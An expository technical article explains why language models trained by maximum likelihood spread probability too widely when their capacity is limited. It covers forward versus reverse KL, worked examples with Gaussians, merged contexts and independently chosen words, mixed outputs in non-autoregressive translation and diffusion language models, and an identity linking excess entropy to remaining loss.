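# Why language models trained by maximum likelihood spread probability too widely when their capacity is limited

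## What maximum-likelihood training asks of a language model

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program can generate text by drawing a token from these probabilities, appending it to the passage and repeating. Developers first train the model by maximum likelihood, which means they adjust its parameters to make a very large corpus of mostly human-written text as probable under the model as they can.

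With enough text and computation, maximum-likelihood training would make a model match the distribution of human text exactly, if the model had the capacity to do so. Actual models lack that capacity. Because of how the loss is calculated, training then favours models that give some probability to everything people write, even if they also give probability to text that nobody would write. The result is usually overdispersion, meaning that the model has more entropy (average uncertainty) than the distribution it should match.

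### Next-token probabilities and log loss

A model $q$ gives a passage of $T$ tokens a probability by multiplying next-token probabilities:

$$q(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} q(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Nobody could store a separate probability for every passage. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens there are roughly $10^{470}$ possible texts of a hundred tokens, as Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, calculates. A neural network therefore computes the factors position by position. It turns the context into one real number for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, the token's logit $z_v$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

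$$q(v\mid x_{<t})=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Exponentials are always positive, so every token in the vocabulary keeps some probability at every position, however badly it fits.

Maximum-likelihood training minimizes the log loss, or cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log q(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ over the tokens of the corpus. With natural logarithms, the loss at a position is 0.69 nats if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 nats if it gave that token 0.01. The probabilities of the other tokens affect the loss only because all the probabilities must sum to one, so giving more to other tokens leaves less for the one that occurred.

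### The part of the loss that training can remove

Let $p$ be the distribution from which the text comes. The expected log loss of $q$ on text from $p$ splits in two once $\log p(x)$ is added and subtracted:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log q(x)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log p(x)]}_{H(p)}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log p(x)-\log q(x)]}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states this as a proposition about language models. The first term, $H(p)$, is the entropy of the data, which is the uncertainty left even for a predictor that knows $p$ perfectly. It doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so training cannot change it. The second term is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. Minimising log loss is therefore equivalent to minimising forward KL.

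Nobody knows how large the first term is for natural language. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran four open models over long English texts and used their log loss as an upper bound on the entropy. On web text, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, though on poetry it seemed to level off. We therefore cannot tell from a model's loss on real text how much of it is KL that a better model could remove, which is why much of the clean evidence comes from artificial data with a known $p$.

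### Two directions of the same divergence

Forward KL averages a log ratio over text from the data. Reverse KL exchanges the roles and averages over text from the model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

A small case shows that the two differ. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, give the context "the cat sat on the", after which "mat", "floor" and "couch" are all reasonable. Suppose these are the only three tokens, that the data has them with probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and that a model assigns 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. In nats, term by term:

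$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=0.50\ln\tfrac{0.50}{0.80}+0.45\ln\tfrac{0.45}{0.10}+0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.10}=-0.235+0.677-0.035=0.407$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=0.80\ln\tfrac{0.80}{0.50}+0.10\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.45}+0.10\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.05}=0.376-0.150+0.069=0.295$$

Most of the forward KL comes from "floor", to which the model gives too little probability, and most of the reverse KL comes from "mat", to which it gives too much. The entropy of the data is 0.856 nats, and adding the forward KL gives the model's log loss, 1.263 nats.

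Developers have a practical reason for using forward KL. A corpus supplies samples from $p$ but not the value of $p(x)$ for a given text, and reverse KL needs that value for text the model produces. The blog post *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) shows that forward KL is the only $f$-divergence whose gradient can be estimated from samples alone. The $f$-divergences are a broad family of measures that average a convex function of the ratio $p/q$. That ratio stays in the gradient of every member except forward KL, where it cancels and leaves only the gradient of the log loss. The proof does not cover measures outside this family.

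### What it costs to miss, and what it costs to leak

In the next version of the data, "mat" and "floor" each follow half the time and a third token, "moon", never does. The table compares four models, with divergences in nats.

| Model's error | mat | floor | moon | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a tenth on "moon" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.11 | infinite |
| Puts half on "moon" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 | infinite |
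| Nearly drops "floor" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Drops "floor" | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.69 |

Under forward KL, a model that writes nonsense half the time scores better than one that writes only sensible text but nearly leaves out one of the two sensible options. Each tenfold cut in the probability of "floor" adds about 1.15 nats, without limit. The zeros in the last two rows are idealisations, because a softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. A real model's forward KL can therefore be arbitrarily large but not infinite, whereas its reverse KL is infinite because it always leaves some probability on "moon".

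The probability a model gives "moon" adds nothing directly to the forward KL sum, because "moon" has a weight of zero in the data. Aboulalaâ describes this as "zero penalty", which is right about the individual term but misleading about the total. The tenth that "moon" holds has to come from "mat" and "floor", and their lower probabilities raise the loss. The increase is small when little probability is moved. If a model takes a share $m$ proportionally from the continuations that do occur, the loss rises by $-\ln(1-m)$, which is 0.01 nats for one per cent and 0.11 for ten.

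Reverse KL swaps the penalties. The penalty for putting any probability on "moon" is severe, while the penalty for dropping "floor" altogether is only 0.69 nats. This is why people call forward KL mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. Textbooks usually illustrate the contrast by fitting one bell curve to two separate peaks.

A small model may still do well to neglect many rare continuations, because the penalty for missing a continuation is weighted by $p(x)$ and grows only with the logarithm of the shortfall. If a continuation occurs once in a thousand times and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, the forward KL is about 0.006 nats, which is less than the penalty for a one per cent leak. But the model must avoid driving the probability of a common continuation close to zero.

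### When the direction matters

Both divergences are zero exactly when $q=p$. If the model family contains the data distribution and training finds the best member, the two directions lead to the same model, and the mass-covering direction spreads probability no more widely than the other. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, add that the gradients also agree to first order once the model is close to its target. They illustrate this with a single softmax layer that learns a next-token distribution for each context. When there were few enough contexts for the layer to match them all, its entropy was almost identical whichever divergence they minimised. The results differed once there were more contexts than the layer could store.

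So the choice of direction affects only how a model fails to match its data, except when the model started training far from its target and has not yet reached it. It is therefore important to know why a given model fails. It can fail for three reasons, which have different effects.

When a model's capacity is limited, the family of distributions it can represent may not include $p$. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, states formally that, under regularity conditions, the forward KL of the maximum-likelihood model converges to the smallest value that any member of the family attains as the corpus grows without bound. If $p$ lies outside the family, that value is above zero. Zucchet and colleagues find that if a language model summarises each context in a vector of width $h$, and each context has $k$ equally likely next tokens from a vocabulary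 of $d$, the number of contexts the output layer can store scales as $hd/k$. Representing every possible choice of $k$ tokens also requires a width of at least $2k$. Capacity therefore runs out first for contexts with many good continuations.

A continuation that occurs once in a million texts will probably be absent from a sample of a hundred thousand. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) discusses this "missing mass" and notes that even a model that generalises well will fail to cover some responses. A few such failures can make the KL very large even when the model covers nearly everything else. Finite data can also lead a model to spread probability too narrowly. Aboulalaâ notes that a model that matched its corpus perfectly would give every new text a probability of zero.

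Cotterell's result concerns the model that a perfect optimiser would find. As Cotterell stresses, gradient descent on a neural network is not guaranteed to find that model, and developers stop training after a finite number of steps anyway. In the simplified setting of Zucchet and colleagues, the KL remaining late in training is inversely proportional to training time and, for small $k$, roughly proportional to $k$. When the true distribution allows several next tokens, training on one sampled token at a time adds noise that more steps at the same learning rate do not remove.

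Of the three sources of error, only limited capacity is a property of the model family. More text or longer training can reduce the errors from finite data and incomplete training without changing the architecture, but neither removes the error from limited capacity. Experiments seldom separate the three. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the Chinchilla model, fitted the loss of many training runs as the sum of a constant for the entropy of natural text, a term that shrinks with model size, and a term that shrinks with the amount of training data. The last term combines the effects of finite data and of stopping after a single pass.

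The same difficulty affects more direct evidence. Zucchet and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 4 million parameters on 100 million tokens of artificial text, in which the previous two words fix the exact probabilities of the next. The model consistently put probability on words that could not follow. This resembles the leak into "moon", which limited capacity would produce, but here the leak had several causes at once. A larger model, wider embeddings, longer training and replacing the sampled tokens in the loss with the true distribution all reduced the error, and enlarging the model stopped helping at the largest sizes because the researchers had held training time fixed. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes a language model as the true distribution mixed with a little of something close to uniform, and suggests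 early stopping as a source of the uniform part. In a single pass over the corpus, every update uses unfamiliar text, so a model that had ruled anything out would soon incur a large loss.

### Modes, precision and recall in text

In statistics, a mode is the most probable outcome. For one position, the mode is the most likely token, and for a whole text it is the most likely sequence. The most likely sequence is a poor guide to what a distribution contains, because sampling hardly ever produces it. If the most likely token has probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, the sequence of those ten tokens has a probability of about one in 2,900.

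When researchers call a divergence mode-seeking, they use "mode" in a broader sense, to mean a region of high probability. For example, some people accept an invitation and others decline, and each answer can be worded in thousands of ways. Any single wording is unlikely, but acceptances as a group are likely, and so are refusals. These groups are two modes, and a model that dropped the refusals would still write varied, fluent replies, but all of them would be acceptances. The boundary between modes is partly a matter of judgement, because strings of text do not lie along a line like the values under a bell curve.

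Precision and recall measure the two kinds of error separately. Precision is how plausible the model's samples are under the data, and recall is how much of the data the model covers. If we count only whether a token can occur at all, the model in the "moon" example that leaks a tenth of its probability has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, and the model that drops "floor" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Hewitt and colleagues use similar measures to judge methods that cut off unlikely words before sampling. They calculate the true probability that the cut removes and the probability left on words the true distribution excludes, and weight each according to which error matters more.

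Forward KL is mainly sensitive to failures of recall, and reverse KL to failures of precision. Precision is hard to measure on real text because nobody has a list of the continuations that people would never write. Recall is hard to measure because a softmax gives every token a positive probability, so if any positive probability counts as coverage, every model has perfect recall until its distribution is truncated. To compare the recall of models before truncation, a researcher has to decide how small a probability counts as a miss.

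## How three kinds of limited model spread their probability

A model with limited capacity may only be able to produce distributions of one shape, may be unable to tell two contexts apart, or may have to choose several words at once without making one choice depend on another. Minimising forward KL makes the model spread its probability too widely under each of these limits, but which outputs receive too much probability depends on the limit. Minimising reverse KL does not always make the model concentrate on a single mode. The cases below can be solved by hand and assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

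### One bell curve for two peaks

Let the data be single numbers. Half of them come from N(−3, 1), the bell curve or Gaussian with mean −3 and variance 1, and half from N(3, 1). The model is one Gaussian with an adjustable mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Its expected log loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log q(x)]=\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[(x-\mu)^2]}{2\sigma^2}.$$

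The data enter this formula only through their average squared distance from $\mu$, which is smallest when $\mu$ is the mean of the data, 0. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero then makes $\sigma^2$ equal to the variance of the data, which is 10. Of this, 1 comes from the width of each peak and 9 from the distance of the peaks from the centre. So the forward-KL solution is N(0, 10). Statisticians call this moment matching, because the mean and the variance are the first two moments of a distribution. Any data with the same mean and variance would give the same solution, even if they had only one peak.

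The density of N(0, 10) is highest at 0, where there is very little data. It is 0.126 there, about 28 times the mixture's density of 0.0044. The model puts a quarter of its probability between −1 and 1, where 2.3 per cent of the data lie.

The table compares it with a Gaussian centered on one peak. All values are in nats, and the entropy of the data is 2.11.

| Model | Entropy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
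|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 10), across both peaks | 2.57 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| N(3, 1), on one peak | 1.42 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

Reverse KL is lowest for a curve very close to N(3, 1) or its mirror image at −3. Wherever that curve has much probability, its density is about twice that of the data, because only half of the data's probability is on that side. The average log ratio is therefore about ln 2, or 0.69. Forward KL is high for the same curve, since half of the data lie around six standard deviations from its centre.

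If the peaks are moved out to −5 and 5, the forward KL of the best single Gaussian rises only to 0.94, even though the Gaussian's density at the midpoint is then more than 50,000 times the data's density there.

In *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, Huszár (2015) used this contrast to argue against maximum likelihood for any model meant to generate realistic samples. Huszár thought mass covering explained why the recurrent networks of the time wrote sequences unlike anything in their training text. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) fitted one Gaussian to a mixture under three criteria. Forward KL gave the broad curve, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence and maximum mean discrepancy each gave a curve that fitted one peak and missed the rest of the data.

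Li and Malik (2018), in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that Huszár's argument for reverse KL assumes access to the true distribution. If a developer has only a finite set of examples, reverse KL to that set is finite only for a model that generates nothing but those examples, and such a model cannot generalise. Huszár had already called reverse KL impractical for much the same reason, so they disagree more about which objective would be ideal than about what to do in practice.

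Theis and colleagues give an extreme example of how little leaked probability can lower a model's score. A model that draws from a good image model 1 per cent of the time and produces noise the other 99 per cent has a log-likelihood at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, per image below the good model's. This is small beside the differences between models on 32 by 32 pixel images, which can be thousands of nats, so nearly all of a model's samples can be worthless without much effect on its score.

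### Why images blur and tokens do not

If the variance in the formula above is fixed, the log loss is the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. A model trained to predict pixels by squared error is therefore doing maximum likelihood with a Gaussian of fixed variance, and its best prediction is again the mean. If the edge of an object could fall on either side of a pixel, so that the pixel is black half the time and white half the time, the best prediction is mid-grey, which appears in neither version of the picture. Averaging many sharp possible images in this way gives a blurred one. Sampling from the Gaussian instead of displaying its mean only adds noise to the blurred picture.

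A bell curve stretched over two peaks is a poor guide to where a language model's excess probability goes, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Token numbers are arbitrary labels, and a softmax can put almost half its probability on "accept", almost half on "decline" and very little on anything else. "Perhaps" may lie between them in meaning, but the loss doesn't reward a model for giving "perhaps" probability where people never write it.

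A narrow output layer can spread probability in a similar way. The layer computes each logit as the dot product of a context vector and a token vector. If one token's vector lay exactly halfway between those of "accept" and "decline", its logit would be the average of theirs, ignoring any per-token bias. The model then could not make "accept" and "decline" equally likely without making the middle token just as likely. A sample would still be an ordinary word, though possibly the wrong one, rather than a mixture of two words.

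### One prediction for two contexts

The next model can produce any distribution over the next token, but it has to use the same one in two different contexts. For example, both contexts could be replies to an invitation that have reached the word "I". In context A, the earlier text makes clear that the writer is free that evening, and in context B that she is away. The two contexts are equally common, and the model does not retain the detail that distinguishes them.

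| | accept | decline | hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in context A | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Data in context B | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Forward-KL solution | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Reverse-KL solution | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.529 |

The forward-KL solution is the arithmetic mean of the two rows of data. Averaging the log loss over both contexts gives

$$-\tfrac12\sum_v p_A(v)\log q(v)-\tfrac12\sum_v p_B(v)\log q(v)=-\sum_v \frac{p_A(v)+p_B(v)}{2}\log q(v),$$

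which is the log loss against the mean distribution, and a model minimises it by matching that mean.

For reverse KL, the average over the two contexts is

$$\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_A)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_B)=\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{\sqrt{p_A(v)\,p_B(v)}}.$$

This is smallest when $q(v)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_A(v)\,p_B(v)}$, the geometric mean. The square root is $\sqrt{0.79\times0.01}=0.089$ for both "accept" and "decline", and 0.20 for "hope". Dividing these three values by their sum, 0.378, gives the last row of the table.

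A geometric mean is small whenever either of its factors is small, so minimising reverse KL gives more probability to the word that is acceptable in both contexts than to "accept" or "decline". Concentrating on one of those two words instead, by using context A's distribution in both contexts, would give an average reverse KL of 1.70 nats, against 0.97 for the geometric mean.

Kim and Baek (2026), in *Explain in Your Own Words*, follow the usual terminology in calling reverse KL mode-seeking when they discuss distillation, the training of a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". The label doesn't fit the three-word model. Averaging two distributions over three words gives another distribution over three words, and KL is convex, so the average's KL is never higher than the mean of the two original KLs. There is therefore a single best solution. Swapping "accept" with "decline" leaves the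 problem unchanged, so that solution must give the two words equal probability. The argument doesn't apply to the bell curves, because the average of two Gaussians with different means is not a Gaussian. Reverse KL could therefore have two solutions there, one on each peak.

Reverse KL does not narrow the distribution much either. The data have an entropy of 0.55 nats in each context, compared with 1.05 for the arithmetic mean (forward KL) and 1.02 for the geometric mean (reverse KL). Reverse KL does reduce the probability of the word that hardly ever occurs in the given context, from 40 to 23.5 per cent. Without the shared word "hope", it would lose this advantage, and both divergences would assign "accept" and "decline" a probability of one half each.

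Reverse KL behaves more like the mode-seeking objective it is known as when one context is more common than the other. If A makes up three quarters of the cases, forward KL gives the majority answer, the minority answer and "hope" probabilities of (0.595, 0.205, 0.20), and reverse KL gives them about (0.54, 0.06, 0.40). Switching to reverse KL removes most of the minority answer's probability, but it also about doubles the probability of "hope".

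Across A and B together, people write "accept" 40 per cent of the time, so the forward-KL solution gives exactly the right probabilities for a reader who can't see the detail that separates the contexts, and is too spread out only for a reader who can. This hedging follows directly from the limit that Zucchet and colleagues measured on how many contexts an output layer can store.

### Two words chosen independently

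The third model can identify its context, but it must predict two words at once. Suppose the English "Thank you" is translated into German as "Danke schön" half the time and "Vielen Dank" the other half. The model has one distribution $a$ for the first word and another $b$ for the second, and it gives every pair the probability $a(w_1)\,b(w_2)$.

| Output | Data | Forward-KL solution | Reverse-KL solution |
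|---|---|---|---|
| Danke schön | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Vielen Dank | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Danke Dank | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Vielen schön | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Because the log of a product is a sum, the log loss is a sum of one term per position, and the model minimizes it by matching the word frequencies at each position. "Danke" and "Vielen" each begin half the translations, and "schön" and "Dank" each end half. Multiplying these frequencies gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter, so half of the model's output is wrong. The forward KL is ln 2, the same as for the model that put half its probability on "moon".

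As with "moon", any probability on a wrong pair makes reverse KL infinite. The only products that avoid both wrong pairs put all their probability on one correct phrase, which gives a reverse KL of ln 2. The table shows one of these two solutions, and the other always produces "Vielen Dank".

Under forward KL, the problem gets much worse as sentences get longer. If two equally common ten-word translations differ at every position, the model gives the same probability to each of the 1,024 combinations of their words. Only two of these combinations are correct, so on average one output in 512 is a correct translation.

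### Mixed phrases in machine translation

This problem first became serious when researchers tried to speed up translation. Ordinary translation models are autoregressive, meaning that they condition each word on the words already produced. In *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, Gu, Bradbury and colleagues (2017) built a model that produced all the words in parallel. They compared a simple version of it to a panel of translators who must each supply one word without hearing what the others chose. Such a model cannot give probability to both "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank" without also giving some to "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön". Gu and colleagues named this the multimodality problem. *Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation* (2022) uses the example worked out above, in which two translations are equally probable.

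The parallel model took 39 milliseconds per sentence, against 408 for the autoregressive one, but its translations were worse. On a standard English–German test, it scored 17.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, while the autoregressive model scored 22.7.

They put much of their work into reducing the number of translations the parallel model had to cover. They had an autoregressive model translate the training sentences and trained the parallel model on those translations, in which "Thank you" has the same German translation every time. This raised the score by about 5 points on another English–German dataset, even though these translations were worse than the human ones they replaced. The model also predicted how many German words each English word should yield, which fixed part of the sentence plan before it chose any words. A final stage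 of training, which included a reverse-KL term, added about 1.5 points. The model still chose words independently of one another, but its target had fewer modes to mix.

Mixed translations can take forms other than "Danke Dank". *DePA* (2022) lists repeated words, words left untranslated and wrong senses of ambiguous words. The first two can arise when two equally likely translations put the same word at different positions. A model that fills the positions independently will include the word twice in a quarter of its samples and leave it out of another quarter. One output from the model of Gu and colleagues has "Stühle" ("chairs") twice in a row where the English describes wheelchairs being bought and sold. But repetition alone doesn't prove that independence is the cause, because their autoregressive model translated the same sentence with "verkauft und verkauft" ("sold and sold").

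The autoregressive model avoids the multimodality problem by conditioning on the previous tokens. *Selective Knowledge Distillation for Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2023) explains that this lets it learn several different translations easily. Once it has written "Danke", for example, it can give "schön" nearly all the probability.

### Parallel decoding in diffusion language models

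The same problem has returned with diffusion language models. The common "masked" kind starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. In each round, as *PIG* (2026) describes, the model computes a distribution for every remaining blank, and the decoder chooses some blanks and commits to a token for each. If the decoder commits to one token per round, each choice can take the earlier ones into account, but if it commits to several, those tokens come from separate distributions, as in the "Danke Dank" case.

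*ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "New City", a mixture of "New York" and "Mexico City". It also proves that, for tokens committed in a single round, the forward KL cannot fall below their total correlation, which is the sum of the tokens' individual entropies minus their joint entropy. For the German phrases, the total correlation is $\ln 2+\ln 2-\ln 2=\ln 2$, so the forward-KL solution in the table reaches the bound. With several rounds, the bound is the sum of the expected total correlations in each round, which is zero when the decoder commits one token at a time.

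Errors build up quickly in their list-shuffling test, where any order is acceptable but no name may appear twice. A perfect model succeeds with probability $6!/6^6$, or about 1.5 per cent, if it fills all six places in one round, and with probability $\tfrac56\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac12$, or about 31 per cent, if it fills two places per round.

Choosing the most probable token at each position can still produce an invalid sequence. Suppose that the possible cities are New York (0.30), New Delhi (0.25), Mexico City (0.25) and Kansas City (0.20). The most probable first word is "New", at 0.55, and the most probable second word is "City", at 0.45. The decoder therefore writes "New City", which is not one of the four cities, even though every probability it used was correct.

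Committing tokens only when the model is confident can also fail. Kang and colleagues asked models to replace exactly one randomly chosen item in a list. With ten items, the model should give each item a 90 per cent probability of staying the same. A decoder that commits every token with a probability above 80 per cent therefore leaves all ten unchanged.

To see whether real models behave this way, Kang and colleagues tested LLaDA 1.5, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on two tasks that involved replacing an item in a list of customers in a queue. When the instruction named the position to replace, the model was right less than half the time even when it committed one token per round, but committing more at once lowered its accuracy only a little further. When it could replace any one item, it was nearly perfect with one token per round and got rapidly worse with more. Further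 training on both tasks taught the model what it had failed to learn about the first, and its accuracy there rose to nearly 100 per cent and stayed high under parallel decoding. Accuracy on the second task still fell with parallel decoding, because training could not remove the independence between tokens committed in the same round.

Mercury, a commercial diffusion model, showed a similar pattern on lists of 5 to 20 names. It reversed lists almost perfectly but failed at shuffling more often as the lists got longer. Autoregressive models did better at shuffling than at reversing. These short, artificial tasks were chosen to expose the problem, and they don't measure how often it spoils ordinary writing.

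Evidence from less artificial tasks is harder to interpret. In *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026) had Dream, an open diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, write short Python programs. It solved 42.7 per cent of the problems when it committed two tokens per round, 17.7 per cent with four and 3.1 per cent with eight. Some of that drop may come from committing early to wrong tokens rather than from mixing. *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) reports that LLaDA can favour "brain" for each of two neighbouring blanks, so that parallel sampling produces "brain brain", and that large models of this type often go back to one token at a time, or sample at a very low temperature, to avoid such combinations. Other decoders try to identify blanks that can safely be filled together. The one in *Dependency-Guided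 Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) predicts which positions depend least on one another and fills those.

Kawamura and colleagues tried to make the separate distributions consistent before the decoder chooses any tokens. Their prompt said that the answer was either Harry Potter or Star Wars, and ordinary parallel decoding made "Harry Wars" the most likely answer. When they replaced each blank with a "soft token", a vector that blends the blank with the most likely candidates, and ran the model again, "Harry Potter" became the most likely answer.

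This resembles the example of the reply to the invitation. If a blend of "Harry" and "Star" had represented uncertainty between the two words, the model's prediction for the next word would have been an arithmetic mean of its predictions after each. On 70 short test prompts, all four models that Kawamura and colleagues tested gave predictions closer to the normalised geometric mean. A geometric mean suppresses any word that one of the candidates rules out and exaggerates whichever candidate has more weight, as in the example where context A was more common.

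The final choices are still independent, so the mixed answers can become rare only if the model gives one phrase more probability than the other. Kawamura and colleagues measured success by reverse KL to the model's own one-at-a-time predictions, and this fell from 2.20 to 0.25 nats for LLaDA. Reverse KL detects "Harry Wars" well, but if the two correct answers should be equally common, it would be only about ln 2 for a model that never again answered "Star Wars".

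### What an autoregressive model can show

Two of these limits don't apply to an ordinary autoregressive model. It doesn't have to fit a bell curve over its vocabulary, so its form doesn't make it produce blur. It also conditions each word on all the words before it, so it isn't forced to choose words independently and write "Danke Dank".

An autoregressive model can, however, fail to tell contexts apart, and hedging can then produce mixed text too. Choosing the second word independently of the first is equivalent to merging the contexts "Danke" and "Vielen". An autoregressive model that cannot distinguish them will give "schön" and "Dank" half the probability each, exactly like the parallel model. A competent model would not lose track of a word it has just written, but it may lose track of a detail from many pages back. A letter that accepts an invitation in its first paragraph and declines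 it in its last contains the same mistake over a longer distance. A better autoregressive model can avoid this mistake, but a parallel decoder can make it even with perfect probabilities at every position.

Treating the German phrases as merged contexts also explains why reverse KL makes the model commit to one of them but not to "accept" or "decline". Forward KL weights each context by how often it occurs in the data, which the model cannot influence. Reverse KL over the whole phrase weights each context by how often the model itself produces it. A model that always starts with "Danke" therefore avoids the ambiguous second step. In the reply to the invitation, the ambiguous text came before the model's output, so the model could not avoid it.

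Language models generally face both situations, since someone else writes the prompt and the model writes the rest. When a model produces most of the text itself, reverse KL should narrow its output considerably. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* reports informal evidence of this. In some early pre-training runs that minimised reverse KL by accident, the models rapidly collapsed, and their outputs were much more alike than those of the models trained with forward KL.

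## How much extra entropy the loss produces

In all three cases solved by hand, the forward-KL solution has more entropy than the data, and the excess equals the remaining forward KL. The single bell curve has an entropy of 2.57 nats, which is the data's 2.11 plus a forward KL of 0.46. The German phrases have an entropy of ln 2 in the data and ln 4 in the model, and the forward KL is ln 2. Zucchet and Linderman prove that this equality holds, on average over contexts, for any softmax model whose log loss has reached a minimum.

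### Deriving the identity

The proof uses only one of the many ways training can change a model, which is to multiply every logit in every context by the same number $s$. A language model can do this by scaling the weights of its output layer. The effect is the same as sampling at temperature $1/s$, so values of $s$ above 1 sharpen all the predictions and values below 1 flatten them.

Let $z_v$ be the logit of token $v$ in context $c$, and let $\mathbb{E}_c$ be the average over training contexts. The log loss of the scaled model is

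$$L(s)=\mathbb{E}_c\Big[-s\sum_v p(v\mid c)\,z_v+\log\sum_v e^{s z_v}\Big].$$

The derivative of the second term is the average logit under the scaled model's own probabilities. At $s=1$, where the model is unchanged, this gives

$$L'(1)=\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\sum_v q(v\mid c)\,z_v-\sum_v p(v\mid c)\,z_v\Big].$$

A logit is a log probability plus a constant, $z_v=\log q(v\mid c)+\log Z(c)$, where $Z(c)$ is the sum of the exponentials in that context. The constant is the same for every token and both sets of probabilities sum to one, so it cancels:

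$$L'(1)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c\Big[-\sum_v p(v\mid c)\log q(v\mid c)\Big]}_{\text{log loss}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c\Big[-\sum_v q(v\mid c)\log q(v\mid c)\Big]}_{\text{entropy of the model}}.$$

At a minimum, no small change of scale can lower the loss, so $L'(1)=0$ and the model's average entropy equals its log loss. The log loss is also the entropy of the data plus the forward KL, and therefore

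$$\mathbb{E}_c[H(q)]=\mathbb{E}_c[H(p)]+\mathbb{E}_c[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)].$$

For the model that could not tell the two invitations apart, this is 1.055 = 0.554 + 0.501 nats.

The formula for $L'(1)$ also shows whether a model that has not reached a minimum is too sharp or too flat. The model that gave "mat", "floor" and "couch" probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 had a log loss of 1.263 nats but an entropy of only 0.639. Because its loss is higher than its entropy, it is too sharp, and flattening it would reduce the loss. The best value of $s$ is one third, which gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The loss and the entropy are then both 1.040 nats. They are still 0.184 nats above the entropy of the data, because a change of scale cannot separate "floor" from "couch" when their logits are equal.

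The proof requires only that training can adjust the overall scale of the logits, so it holds for a model of any size, however close it is to the data. Among models trained to convergence on the same data, a higher loss therefore means a higher entropy. Minimising reverse KL doesn't guarantee this, because the same argument then constrains the spread of the model's log probabilities instead of its entropy.

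*Stability as a Liability* (Meng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that stable maximum-likelihood training lowers entropy and concentrates a model on a few modes, but its proof assumes a model that can match its finite corpus exactly. The forward KL is then zero, and the identity also implies that the model's entropy falls to that of the corpus, which contains a tiny fraction of all possible texts. This fits the paper's definition of mode collapse, though most people would call it memorisation. The paper also wrongly claims that forward KL doesn't penalise a model for dropping part of its corpus. Assigning zero probability to any text in the corpus makes forward KL infinite. The experiments used a feedback mechanism that regulated the model's output statistics during training, so the repetitive text they produced may not have come from the log loss.

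### A single layer with too many contexts

Zucchet and Linderman could measure the excess entropy directly in their single softmax layer because they chose its target distributions. Each of 2,048 contexts had a fixed random vector of 128 numbers and its own target distribution over 64 tokens. Each target had the same entropy as a choice among n equally likely tokens, with n between 1 and 16. Specifying all the targets takes about 129,000 numbers, but the layer had only about 8,300 adjustable weights.

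Every training step used all the contexts and their full target distributions, so there was no sampling error. Training lasted 40,000 steps, and more would have gained little. Nearly all of the excess entropy must therefore have come from limited capacity. Further runs varied the number of contexts from 192 to 67,584 and, separately, the uncertainty of the targets. Under forward KL, the layer always ended with more entropy than its targets, and the difference grew with the number of contexts.

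They also derived a formula for targets that are close to uniform. With $n$ contexts, vectors of width $h$ and a vocabulary of $d$ tokens, the excess is approximately

$$\Big(1-\frac{h}{n}\Big)\big(\ln d-H(p)\big).$$

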